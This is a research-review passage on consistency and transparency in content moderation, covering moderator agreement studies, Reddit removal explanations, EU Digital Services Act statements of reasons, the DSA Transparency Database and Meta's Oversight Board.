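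Gazzetta's own moderators had originally rejected 29 per cent of the same 1,500 comments. Pavlopoulos and colleagues attribute the difference to periods when the site told its moderators to be stricter, for example during violent events. Changes in instructions can thus make decisions inconsistent over time, even if the moderators stay the same.

People also change their judgements of a text when nothing else has changed. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), 16 crowdworkers labelled the same texts twice, two weeks apart. They gave the same answer 74 per cent of the time, both across four tasks and for offensive language alone. Different people agreed on offensive language 68 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than the crowdworkers agreed with their own earlier answers. The researchers had chosen texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about,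 so ordinary comments would probably produce more stable answers.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that comparing the two kinds of disagreement would reveal its cause, but their experiment did not confirm this. If two moderators disagree but each gives the same answer again later, they probably interpret the rule differently. If neither gives a stable answer, the comment may be ambiguous. This is a sensible way to decide whether to discuss the rule or the comment, but experts' labels of the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward did not match the patterns of disagreement.

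### Sending likely disagreements to a panel

Reddit moderators disagree about as often as the Gazzetta annotators. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which moderators who judged the same comments disagreed on 23 per cent of them. Normally nobody notices the disagreement, because only one moderator handles each comment.

The Venire system sends several moderators the comments most likely to cause disagreement. It uses a BERT model trained on a forum's records to predict how each moderator would decide. In the most effective version, it compares one moderator's decision with the predicted majority. If they differ, a second moderator votes, and a third settles any tie.

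Koshy and colleagues simulated this with existing judgements and counted how often the final decision matched the majority view of everyone who had judged the comment. On a large set of toxicity ratings, sending just over 30 per cent of comments to a panel worked almost as well as sending all of them. When crowdworkers applied r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness, about 60 per cent had to go to a panel. That would be a lot of extra work for volunteers, and one moderator told the researchers that building consensus is not always worth it.

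Sending the most controversial comments to a panel did not bring decisions much closer to the majority. When opinion is almost evenly divided, another vote is almost as likely to come from the minority as from the majority. The panel may still be useful because it shows the team that a rule needs discussion.

Venire hides earlier votes until a moderator has voted, which keeps the votes independent, but it does not hide the model's predictions. Three of the six moderators who tried the system felt the predictions did not change their views on removal, but one moderator said that if they were unsure and the model seemed certain, "I would probably just go with what the model predicts". If several moderators did this, the panel could be unanimous without anyone having formed an independent opinion.

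### Whether rule labels increase agreement

No published experiment seems to directly test whether showing moderators a rule label makes them agree more often. Kath and colleagues write that explanations drafted by language models make enforcement more consistent, but they cite no experiment for this.

The nearest evidence comes from a study without AI. In a pilot for *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), one group of annotators decided whether comments were hate speech as defined in Maltese criminal law. Another group answered a series of questions, such as whether a comment was negative and whether it targeted a minority, and the researchers derived a yes-or-no verdict from the answers. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two people, was 0.54 for the first group and 0.69 for the second.

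This suggests that breaking a rule into parts can help people apply it consistently. But the pilot had only 24 annotators, and the two groups used different definitions, so the questions may have helped only because the definition that came with them was clearer. The annotators also found the reasons themselves, whereas a rule label gives them an answer they may simply accept.

*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that when people judged whether one sentence follows from another, those who gave the same type of reason were very likely to choose the same label. This does not show that giving two moderators the same reason would improve their decisions.

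### How a shared wrong label can hide mistakes

In the baking example, suppose the moderators are right about all 80 comments they agree on. On each of the other 20, one moderator is right and the other is wrong, so their average accuracy is 50 per cent on these comments and 90 per cent overall.

Now suppose a system attaches "Be civil" to all 20, and both moderators follow it. Only four of these comments actually break a rule.

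| | Without labels | Both follow the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | 80% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Average accuracy | 90% | 84% |

The moderators now agree perfectly but make more mistakes. They also cite the same rule for the 20 comments, so measuring agreement on reasons would not reveal the problem either.

Following the system improves accuracy on disputed comments only if it is right about more than half of them. Models may have difficulty reaching even that level. In Alipour and colleagues' tests, the best model did little better than guessing on comments that Reddit moderators had disputed. Following such a model could make moderators' decisions more uniform without making them more accurate. Some forums may still prefer this because users would at least receive the same treatment.

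An experiment could separate real improvement from copying by including wrong labels. Moderators from one forum would judge the same comments, and researchers would randomly show each moderator no label, the correct label or a plausible wrong one. The moderators would choose an action and a rule. A panel that had never seen the labels would set the correct answers, so that the labels could not influence the standard.

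| How moderators use the label | Effect of correct labels | Effect of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| They check it against the comment | Agreement and accuracy rise | Accuracy stays about the same |
| They copy it | Agreement and accuracy rise | Agreement rises and accuracy falls |

Correct labels alone could not distinguish the two. The group without labels should also judge some comments again after two weeks, to measure how often people change their minds anyway. The experiment also needs a control for practice, because in the project behind *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts*, agreement between paired annotators rose from 69 to 93 per cent over four rounds without any AI explanations.

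Researchers could begin with the moderators' anonymised decisions in the Snapchat data, which Calabrese and colleagues have published. About eight moderators judged each post in each display. Comparing how much they agreed on the harmless posts with and without the false explanations would show whether those explanations led more moderators to the same wrong decision.

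## What users do when told why a post was removed

If moderators copy the rule label into a removal explanation, the author of the removed comment may read it too. In the baking forum, the author of the sourdough reply might receive a message saying that the reply broke rule 3, "No medical advice". The message could affect the author in four ways, and researchers measure each differently.

| Outcome | Possible reaction | How researchers can measure it |
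|---|---|---|
| Understanding the rule | "So I can't tell people what is safe with an allergy" | Questions about what the rule forbids |
| Accepting the decision | "Fair enough" | Ratings of fairness |
| Breaking fewer rules | Shares recipes without calling them safe | Share of later comments that moderators remove |
| Leaving | Never comments again | Activity after the removal |

An author can understand the rule but still resent the removal, or accept the removal but keep posting as before. Users who leave also stop breaking rules, so violations can fall because a community is losing members. Nearly all the evidence comes from Reddit, and much of it concerns posts that start a discussion rather than the comments below them.

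### Confusion, fairness and the wish to post again

Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users within hours of having a post removed. Their program collected new posts from randomly chosen subreddits, waited three hours, and invited the users whose posts had been removed. About 8 per cent of those invited completed the survey. Most respondents were men, and more than half were under 25.

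Many respondents had not known about the removal, because Reddit did not automatically notify authors at the time. Forty-two per cent learned of it from the survey invitation, and only 40 per cent said they had received an explanation. About 60 per cent thought the removal was unfair, and 24 per cent thought it was fair.

The survey's most quoted figures come from the open-ended answers of 849 people. Of these, 37 per cent wrote that they did not understand why their post was removed, 18 per cent accepted the removal as appropriate, and only 3 per cent mentioned having learned how to post successfully. The survey did not ask everyone directly whether they understood the reason, so the 37 per cent leaves out confused users who wrote about something else.

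Users who had received an explanation rated the removal as fairer and were slightly more willing to post in the same subreddit again. After the researchers accounted for age, education, gender and history on Reddit, the standardised coefficients, which are in units of standard deviations, were 0.384 for fairness and 0.088 for posting again. Given how widely the answers varied, these correspond to differences of roughly one point on the five-point fairness scale and a quarter of a point on the scale for posting again.

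The explanation may not have caused all of this difference. Moderators who explain removals may also write clearer rules, and users who found the rules clear were more likely to see the removal as fair and to want to post again.

Among the 360 people who had received an explanation, those who learned something new from it rated the removal as fairer. Whether they thought a human or a bot had sent the explanation made no significant difference. The researchers suggest this is because human moderators often paste in prepared texts, which read much like a bot's.

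Users who said they had read the rules before posting were less likely to consider the removal fair (coefficient −0.314). Some believed they had followed the rules, and others found the rules too subjective. Moderators removed one user's post about vaporwave, a style of music and art, because they decided it did not fit the subreddit's "aesthetic". The user knew which rule the moderators had applied but disagreed with them about what vaporwave is, so a correct rule label would not have settled the dispute. The user planned to post less.

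Users who accept a removal do not always change their behavior. Some who accepted it described themselves as trolls and had expected it. Another kept posting inappropriate material in a subreddit for fans of the Patriots, an American football team, because he hated the team.

### Later violations and later posts

A survey can record what people intend to do, but researchers need records of later activity to find out whether they do it. *Balancing Acts*, a study of post removal on Reddit, notes that sanctions such as bans may provoke a backlash in which users write more but worse posts, whereas learning theory predicts that a removal teaches users the guidelines.

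Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, looked for signs that users learn from removal explanations in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. They sorted the explanations by topic and used regression models to relate them to users' later posts and removals. According to the abstract, explanations reduced the odds of later removals, and those from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

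Jhaver and colleagues report in their later study of bystanders that users who received explanations also posted less afterwards. The survey seems to contradict this, since such users said they were slightly more willing to post again. But it recorded intentions soon after the removal, and only from the small share of users who agreed to take part. People who had already decided to leave Reddit were probably less likely to answer.

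The fall in posting also makes the fall in removals harder to interpret. Users who post less have fewer posts to remove, so only a fall in removals per post would suggest that they had learned the rules. Moderators may also prefer to explain removals to users who seem sincere, and those users might have improved without an explanation.

A newer study had similar results. Liangfei Qiu and a co-author followed about 10,000 users in 40 subreddits, according to the UF Warrington College of Business, where Qiu is a professor. After a removal, users broke fewer rules and their posts received more upvotes. Both effects were stronger when users had received explanations or guidelines.

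### Did the removal cause the improvement?

People may behave better after a removal simply because they have calmed down. Someone who insults another user in a heated argument will often be more polite the next day, whether or not a moderator steps in. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* tried to separate the effect of removal from that of calming down in r/changemyview, a debate forum where moderators removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018.

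The researchers first compared the ten comments users made before a removal with the ten they made after it. Afterwards, users broke fewer rules, swore less, commented more often and changed other people's minds more often. All of these improvements could be explained by users calming down.

The researchers then used the delay before moderators act. In about 40 per cent of cases, more than two hours passed before the removal, and some users kept commenting in the meantime. These users had already broken a rule but did not yet know that a moderator would act.

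Suppose Ana and Ben each break a rule, and moderators remove Ana's comment after 120 minutes and Ben's after 130. The researchers would compare Ana's last comment before the 120-minute mark with her first one after it. They would do the same for Ben, using a second comment from before his own removal. Ben's change shows what the passing of time does by itself, so they subtract it from Ana's:

effect of removal = (Ana after − Ana before) − (Ben after − Ben before)

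With many such pairs, the values become rates. If violations fell from 20 to 12 per cent among users like Ana and from 20 to 18 per cent among users like Ben, the estimated effect of removal would be −8 − (−2), or −6 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.)

The real comparison showed a drop in violations immediately after a removal, both in the discussion where the user had broken the rule and in other discussions. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* found no convincing evidence that removal caused the other improvements. But the method covers only one comment after the removal, so it would not detect slower learning.

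It also covers only users who stayed. Users who had a comment removed left the forum somewhat more often than other members, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier activity.

The drop in violations can't be credited to the explanation. Moderators there usually reply with the reason for a removal, so users usually got the removal and the explanation together. They also faced a temporary ban after a third removal within six months. The explanation, the loss of the comment or the threat of a ban could each have made them more careful. The 32-million-post study compared explained removals with unexplained ones, but it could not show as clearly that the explanation caused the difference.

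### People who see someone else's explanation

Users other than the author of a removed post also read public explanations of the removal. Jhaver and colleagues studied these bystanders in r/AskReddit and r/science, using data from December 2021 to December 2022. They report 85.5 million posts and comments, but their dataset table lists only about 5.8 million.

The researchers searched for stock phrases that moderators use in explanations and found 257 explanations in r/AskReddit and 379 in r/science from June 2022. Reddit does not publish what people read, so they counted as bystanders everyone who had commented in the same discussion, except the person whose post was removed. Some bystanders may have left before the explanation appeared.

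They compared these bystanders with users of the same subreddit who had not commented in any such discussion. To compare similar people, they estimated how likely each person was to become a bystander (a propensity score) from their earlier activity, votes, removals and vocabulary. They then grouped users with similar scores and compared how the behaviour of bystanders and other users changed within each group. This left nearly 5,000 bystanders in each subreddit and well over 100,000 users for comparison.

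| Change among bystanders, relative to the comparison group | r/AskReddit | r/science |
|---|---|---|
| Posting frequency | +0.453 | +0.025 |
| Comments as a share of all activity | +0.193 | +0.216 |
| Share of their posts that moderators removed | 0.000 | +0.001 |

Bystanders wrote about one more post or comment every two days in r/AskReddit and one more every 40 days in r/science, if posting frequency is measured per day, as it was when the researchers matched the users. The researchers suggest that an explanation shows bystanders that a forum is well run, which encourages them to take part.

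The way the researchers chose the groups could produce the same result. Every bystander had commented in June, when the explanation appeared. Members of the comparison group only had to have been active at some point in the previous six months, and the researchers assigned each a random date in June as the start of their "after" period. Some may have stopped using the subreddit by then, which would make bystanders look more active even if none had read an explanation. A fairer test would require everyone in the comparison group to have commented on their assigned date.

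A simpler explanation for the lack of effect on removals is that the researchers counted only removed posts. Bystanders mostly write comments, so any improvement in those would not have shown up. Explaining one rule might also help people follow that rule without affecting whether they follow the others.

The researchers had planned to compare explanations written by bots with those written by humans. But bots wrote every explanation in r/AskReddit and humans wrote every one in r/science, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the sender from the effect of the subreddit.

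Public explanations may also embarrass the post's author. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a discussion among people who run online forums, one participant argued that users hate being "shamed" in public and may hold a grudge that causes trouble later. A private message avoids this, but other users can't learn from it.

### Bots and human moderators in 11.8 million notices

In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) compared bots with human moderators using 11.8 million public removal notices from 61,261 subreddits, sent between January 2021 and December 2025. They sorted the senders by username into bots, shared "modteam" accounts and moderators' personal accounts, then estimated how likely each user was to have responded with self-censorship, resistance or compliance.

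Self-censorship means a sharp fall in posting. The researchers count a user's posts in a fixed period before and after the notice, and add one to the first number for the removed post:

x = log(posts after / (posts before + 1))

P(self-censorship) = 1 / (1 + e^(1.443(x + 1.846)))

The probability reaches 0.5 when a user's posting falls by about 84 per cent. The researchers chose this threshold because only 5 per cent of Reddit users in general have a steeper month-to-month fall.

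Resistance means that a user keeps receiving notices. It depends on r, the number of further notices divided by the sum of later posts and further notices:

P(resistance) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(r − 0.5)))

(The formula in the paper has 0.2 where this one has 20, but the accompanying text and the reported results fit 20.) Compliance is what remains:

P(compliance) = (1 − P(self-censorship)) × (1 − P(resistance))

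The table applies these formulas to four invented users, each of whom had written nine posts before the one that moderators removed.

| Later posts | Further notices | Self-censorship | Resistance | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

The second user receives two more notices but has the same compliance score as the first, who receives none. The fourth breaks no further rules but has a low score. "Compliance" in this study therefore mostly measures whether people keep posting, and only weakly indicates whether they have learned a rule. If moderators remove later posts without a public notice, those removals do not lower the score either.

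Notices from bots were followed by the highest compliance and the least self-censorship. The table shows the differences in average probability and what the notices were about. Its percentages do not add up to 100 because it leaves out some categories.

| | Bots | Modteam accounts | Personal accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of notices | 10.2 million | 0.6 million | 1.1 million |
| Account issues | 55% | 18% | 15% |
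| Formatting | 18% | 16% | 14% |
| Forbidden topics and similar rules | 8% | 29% | 26% |
| Harmful or illegal content | 0.5% | 7% | 4% |
| Self-censorship, compared with bots | – | +0.085 | +0.072 |
| Compliance, compared with bots | – | −0.078 | −0.045 |

Zhou and colleagues call this an "impersonality advantage". They think users see a bot's notice as the routine application of a rule, but a message from a person as a judgement. They suggest that modteam accounts discourage users most because nobody can tell who is behind them, which makes an appeal seem hopeless.

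The different mix of violations may also explain the result. More than half of the bots' notices concerned accounts that were too new, unverified or short of karma. These users may have written nothing objectionable and only needed to wait or earn more votes. They also had little earlier activity to cut back. A newcomer who had never posted before and writes one post after the notice counts as unchanged.

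But the mix of violations can't account for the whole difference. Average self-censorship ranged from 0.081 for formatting to 0.145 for harmful or illegal content. Even if bots had handled only formatting and modteam accounts only harmful content, the gap would be 0.064, less than the 0.085 the researchers found. They also report that bots did better within every category, most clearly for harmful content.

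Those categories are broad, however. "Harmful or illegal content" includes both copyright infringement and sexual content involving minors, and bots probably catch different cases than humans do. Human moderators may also be more likely to ban the user, and a banned user looks the same in the data as one who has chosen not to post. Speed could matter too, because a bot can point out a badly formatted title within seconds, while the author is still there to fix it.

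The forums also differ. Bots sent notices in nearly 52,000 subreddits, while modteam accounts sent them in only about 1,600. A stronger test would compare bots and humans enforcing the same rule in the same subreddit.

The Reddit studies give no sign that users respond better to a notice from a human than to one from a bot. The survey and the 32-million-post study found no significant difference, and Zhou and colleagues found a small one in favour of bots. Zhou and colleagues' data contain only removals with a notice, so they cannot show whether giving a reason works better than removing a post silently.

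### The wording of a notice

Zhou and colleagues also examined how the language of a notice relates to what users do next. They used LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as emotion or causation, and combined the counts into broader measures of style.

Users resisted more when notices were longer and more elaborate, especially when the removal was for poor quality or harmful content. They resisted less when notices used many words about causes and insight. Logical connectives, such as "and" or "because", were associated with more resistance when the problem was the user's account and less when it was formatting, perhaps because a user can follow the reasoning and correct the format.

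The researchers suggest that a long justification makes an offence seem more serious and provokes defiance. Moderators may also write more to people who are already arguing with them. Most of the apparent differences between kinds of violation could be due to chance, since only 33 of the 480 combinations the researchers tested remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

This is a modest argument for keeping explanations short in a system that writes them as free text. But word counts don't measure whether an explanation was right, which probably matters more to the person reading it.

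### When a language model chooses the reason

The explanations in these studies came mainly from human moderators or from bots that followed fixed conditions. When AutoModerator removes a post and gives the reason as an account that is two days old in a forum that requires seven, that reason is almost certainly correct, and it is also what triggered the removal. Neither is certain when a language model chooses the rule. In PluRule, GPT-5.2 missed the cited rule more often than not, and a model can quote a suitable rule that played no part in its decision.

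The finding that users respond similarly to bots and humans therefore applies to who delivers the message, and may not extend to who chooses the reason. If a moderator checks the model's rule label before sending it, the explanation is much like the ones in these studies. The older results are weak evidence of how users would respond to a system that removes a comment and names the rule by itself, as Rules Hub could if it also notified commenters.

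A wrong label could undo the benefits in different ways, depending on how well the user knows the rules. A member of the baking forum who knows them would see that "Be civil" protects only other members, and would probably find the removal of the sourdough reply unfair. A newcomer might accept the label because it sounds reasonable and tells them something new. They would then rate the removal highly for fairness but remain unaware of the rule on medical advice. Researchers who surveyed users only about fairness would count this as a success.

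*Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook had censored, notes that researchers still know little about how users understand and accept algorithmic moderation decisions. No experiments published in 2025 or 2026 seem to have given users a removal reason chosen by a language model and then tracked their behaviour. Sekwenz and colleagues' 2026 experiment came close, since a model suggested legal provisions to ordinary users, but those users were reporting other people's posts.

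A forum could run such an experiment by randomly sending the authors of removed comments one of three messages:

- a notice of the removal without a reason;
- the rule that a moderator chose;
- the rule that a model chose, without a moderator's check.

The third message would give some people a false reason, which is an ethical problem. The researchers who studied r/changemyview decided against a randomised experiment partly on ethical grounds. Moderators could reduce the harm by reviewing the model's labels a few days later and correcting the wrong ones, but the experiment could then measure only the labels' immediate effects.

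To test understanding, the researchers could show each author several new comments and ask which ones break the same rule. They could ask separately whether the removal was fair. Moderators would judge each author's later comments without knowing which message the author had received. The analysis must include authors who never came back. Otherwise, if a message drove away the most troublesome users, the rest would seem to have learned from it.

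If 10 per cent of users broke a rule in their next comment after a bare notice and 8 per cent did so after a correct reason, the experiment would need about 3,200 returning users in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few forums could supply that many alone, so several would have to take part.

A system could also name the rule before anyone sees the comment. Reddit's Post Guidance gives users feedback in time to correct a post, according to *PDN Pro-Social*, the Prosocial Design Network's page for an event about testing the tool. In their 2019 survey paper, Jhaver and colleagues recommended such warnings for rules that software can check. With a warning, the person who wrote the sourdough reply could delete the advice and keep the recipe. But a wrong warning could make someone abandon a harmless comment, and moderators would have no removal to review.

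## The duty to tell users which rule was applied: EU law and Meta's Oversight Board

In most of the Reddit studies, moderators chose to explain their removals or set up a bot to do it. European Union law now requires companies that host users' content to give reasons. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has faced pressure from its Oversight Board to name the specific rule it applies. Users had been complaining about missing reasons for years before that.

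### What 380 users could not find out

Suzor, Myers West and colleagues (2019), in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?*, analysed 380 survey responses from people who had lost a post or an account, mostly on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. The respondents sent their answers to Onlinecensorship.org, a campaign website, between November 2015 and August 2017.

Only 190 of them were confident that they understood what the platform had done, and 108 were unsure which content had triggered the action. Facebook suspended one Australian's page, which had many contributors, for "malicious or misleading content" without identifying the post. The owner guessed that it was either a post about authoritarianism in American politics or one about a Chinese plan for a global power grid.

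Without a specific reason, more than half of the people offered their own theories about the platform's motives, and 96 suspected political bias. One thought that Facebook's young staff were targeting conservatives, while another suspected that male moderators were hostile to feminists. A specific reason might not have convinced either of them, but they could have checked it.

These people chose to report their cases to a campaign, so they were probably angrier than most users. The figures show what kinds of information were missing, not how often platforms failed to provide it.

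Suzor and colleagues recommend that a notice identify the content, the rule, how the platform found the content, and who or what made the decision. The Santa Clara Principles, a declaration that civil society groups and academics published in May 2018, similarly call on platforms to tell users which content was at issue, which specific rule it broke, how it was detected, and by whom. The two lists are nearly the same but not independent, because Suzor and colleagues took part in the declaration, which drew on early findings from their research.

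### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, applies to every company that stores content for its users. A company that restricts content because it is illegal or breaks the company's terms must send the affected user a statement of reasons. This duty covers removing posts, demoting them (showing them to fewer people), stopping payments and suspending accounts.

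The statement must include:

- the restriction, and where relevant the countries it covers and how long it lasts;
- the facts and circumstances the company relied on, including whether it acted on a report;
- any use of automation to find the content or make the decision;
- the law or contractual term the company relied on, and why the content breaks it;
- the ways in which the user can challenge the decision.

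This information must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances" and must allow the user to challenge the decision. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the law sets no benchmark for this, so platforms largely decide for themselves how specific to be.

Article 17 has three exceptions. A company owes no statement if it has no electronic contact details for the user, or if the content is "deceptive high-volume commercial content" (roughly, spam). The article also does not apply when a court or public authority orders the removal of illegal content, because another article covers what the company must tell the user then.

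Small companies must send statements too, although the law exempts most of them from running an internal complaints system. It is less clear whether the duty applies to volunteer moderators. Article 17 refers to the provider of the service and its terms, and does not mention volunteers or the rules they write for their own forums.

### Two notices for the sourdough reply

Suppose a company in the EU runs the baking forum and has made the forum's rules part of its terms. Its software flags the sourdough reply, and an employee removes it. The company could send this notice:

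> We removed your comment because it violates our community guidelines. Please read them before you post again.

This is inadequate because the author would not learn which rule the company applied, why the comment broke it or how to challenge the removal. An adequate notice would fill in each part:

| Required information | Adequate notice |
|---|---|
| Restriction | "We have permanently removed your reply in the thread 'Bread for my son' in all countries." |
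| Facts | "You wrote: 'Sourdough is safe for coeliacs, give your son a slice.' Nobody had reported the reply." |
| Automation | "Our software flagged the reply. An employee read it and decided to remove it." |
| Ground | "Rule 3 of our terms, 'No medical advice', forbids telling people what they can safely eat with an illness or allergy." |
| Why the content breaks it | "You told a parent that a child with coeliac disease can eat sourdough." |
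| Redress | "You can complain to us free of charge within six months, go to a certified dispute settlement body, or go to court." |

A moderation system could draft most of this. The rule label supplies the ground, a highlighted span supplies the quotation, and a free-text explanation connects the two. The employee would still have to check that the label was right.

### The public database

Online platforms, apart from most small ones, must also send their statements to the DSA Transparency Database, which anyone can search. It listed about 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026, according to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026).

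The European Commission's *API and Schema* describes the fields a platform fills in. The platform must state whether the content was illegal or only incompatible with its terms. If the content was only incompatible, the platform must also cite the contractual ground, in up to 500 characters, and explain why the content breaks it, in up to 2,000. Another required field, for the facts, allows up to 5,000 characters. Two other fields record whether software detected the content and how far the decision was automated.

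The platform must also choose a category, such as "Self-harm" or "Scams and/or fraud", from a fixed list. No specific category fits bad advice about bread and coeliac disease well, so the platform would probably choose "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Someone who saw only the category would learn almost nothing, even if the author had received the adequate notice.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the database does not include the moderated content or the user's options for redress. A researcher can therefore see that a company cited a rule against medical advice, but cannot check whether the comment contained any.

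### How specific the entries are

Brandes took one statement from each of 25 platforms, including Reddit, Pinterest and Airbnb, and checked whether its free text explained why the item fell under the rule. Eighteen of the statements did not. Fifteen of these only restated the ground or category, only described the process, or named no rule. The other three named a narrower rule but did not identify what in the item had broken it.

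Six of the remaining seven gave a short reason, for example that an item contained "pre-owned products". Only one passed a stricter test that required a statement of fact about the item. It concerned a browser extension that requested two named permissions it did not use.

Brandes had expected most of the statements to explain how the rule applied. But the sample is very small, 23 of the statements came from one day, and a language model graded the statements before Brandes checked its grades. Users may also have received more detail than the platforms put in the public database.

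The database's categories may contribute to the problem. Ranucci and colleagues note that "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions" includes nudity, age restrictions and goods that a platform does not allow, although other categories cover many of the same violations. A marketplace that removes a banned product could therefore correctly choose either "Unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products" or "Other violation".

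The same researchers used GPT-4.1 to match the terms of 31 large services to the categories. This evidence is weaker because the model's choices often differed from those of the one person who checked a sample (precision 0.30, recall 0.43).

They also cite an estimate from *Automated Transparency* (2024) that over 99.8 per cent of statements rest on a platform's terms rather than on a law. They treat this as a sign of catch-all reporting, but the figure doesn't measure how often platforms name the rule they applied. The schema records the ground and the category separately, so a platform can base a removal on its terms and still choose "Self-harm" as the category and cite an exact clause.

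Some researchers have tried to work out which clause a platform applied when its statement doesn't name one. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) describes a project that used language models to match TikTok's statements to the most relevant parts of its policies. This may help a reader understand a vague statement, but the clause that fits best is not necessarily the one TikTok applied.

### Mismatched records after the 2025 changes

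Large platforms also publish regular reports of their moderation totals. Since 1 July 2025, they have had to use the Commission's standard templates for these reports, and the Commission adjusted the database to match. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the reports with the database for the second half of 2025, using all 630 million statements from eight social media platforms.

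The table shows how often platforms enforced their terms on their own initiative. The two columns should be about the same.

| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
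| LinkedIn | 0.2 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The gaps make the database a poor basis for comparing platforms, but they do not prove that users received no notice. A platform may count actions differently in the two places, or send the user a statement and fail to copy it to the database.

The information about automation is also unreliable. Meta's reports describe extensive automated moderation on Facebook and Instagram, yet the company marked none of its statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X usually acted on the same day the content appeared. If the notices to users contain the same information, the platforms have misinformed many people about how they reached their decisions.

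*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an audit of the database's first 100 days, had already found widespread inconsistencies. Trujillo and colleagues conclude that the new templates improved the form of the reports but did not make platforms apply the same definitions. They recommend clearer definitions of automation, more mandatory fields on the grounds for a decision, and automatic checks before publication.

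Automatic checks would catch wrong country codes and missing totals, but not every empty answer. In one of Brandes's 25 statements, the required field for the facts contained only the word "VIDE", French for "empty". A check for blank fields would accept it.

Regulators have concentrated on other parts of the law. The Commission has opened several proceedings over alleged transparency failures, and in December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros over its paid blue ticks, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. The fine did not concern X's statements of reasons. Users can also go to court. In July 2024, an Amsterdam court ruled that X had broken Article 17 when it made a Dutch user's account harder to find without properly explaining why.

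### The Oversight Board's request for the specific rule

Meta created the Oversight Board to review its decisions on content. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its recommendations do not.

One of the Board's first decisions, in January 2021, concerned a Facebook post that used a slur for Azerbaijanis. Facebook had told the author that the post broke its hate speech policy, but not that the problem was the slur. Because that policy contains many separate prohibitions, the notice gave the author little more than a violation category. The Board agreed with the removal but recommended that the company always tell users the specific rule it is enforcing.

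Meta first introduced more detailed notices in English for hate speech. By the time of the Board's annual report for 2022, it had introduced them worldwide for its policies on hate speech, bullying and harassment, and dangerous individuals and organisations. It had also started telling users whether a person or software had removed their content.

The Board publicly tracks its recommendations, separating changes that Meta has demonstrated with published information from those Meta has only reported. Meta can fairly easily demonstrate a new notice by publishing its wording. Checking whether the notices usually name the right rule would require a sample of real decisions and the posts they concerned.

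### Language models and fewer reviewers

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI models for moderation. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board welcomed the prospect of better explanations for users and fewer wrongful removals. It also warned that language models have biases, invent information, and struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

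On 1 October 2026, the Board announced research that will draw on confidential early access to Meta's new system and lead to guidance for the whole industry. The Board has asked the public how companies should inform users about decisions by language models, how appeals should work, and how to test and audit the systems. The announcement gives no results, so we can't tell from it whether the explanations have improved.

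In June, The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90 per cent of the review workload for certain formats by the end of the year. That would not necessarily mean cutting 90 per cent of jobs.

Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes a November report in the Guardian that Meta had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds. Harrison Dupré relates that employees also told the newspaper that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision corrected. A precise notice is of limited use if nobody reads the user's reply. The cuts also matter for the DSA because Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids platforms to leave these decisions to software alone.

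Meta replied that users can appeal, and that its newer systems find 10 per cent more violations than human reviewers and make fewer mistakes. These figures are averages from the company's own tests, and results may be worse in some languages. They also do not measure how often a notice names the right rule, so removing the sourdough reply under "Be civil" could count as correct.

### A complete notice with the wrong reason

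Suppose the baking company's software chooses rule 1 for the sourdough reply, and the employee accepts the label. The notice quotes "those clowns know nothing", cites "Be civil", and explains that the author insulted doctors. It describes the automation accurately and lists every form of redress. The notice contains everything Article 17 requires, even though it cites the wrong rule.

The author could discover this mistake by comparing the quotation with the text of rule 1. Brandes built a similar example, a truthful record of a decision in which somebody had misapplied a rule. The record passed all of Brandes's automatic checks, but a reader who applied the stated rule to the listed evidence would reach a different result. A specific reason is therefore valuable even when it is wrong, because it gives the user something to dispute, which a reference to "community guidelines" does not.

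An unfaithful reason is much harder to discover, because the notice can cite the right rule even if something else triggered the flag. Brandes also wrote a record that falsely described a split decision as unanimous. Readers could discover this only by comparing the record with an outside source, such as the log of the original votes.

Article 17 requires a company to state the facts and the ground it "relied on" for its decision. This wording seems to rule out citing a rule that a language model looked up afterwards, even if the rule fits well. But the article contains no test for whether the company relied on the rule it cites, and the public database could not support one because it does not include the moderated content.

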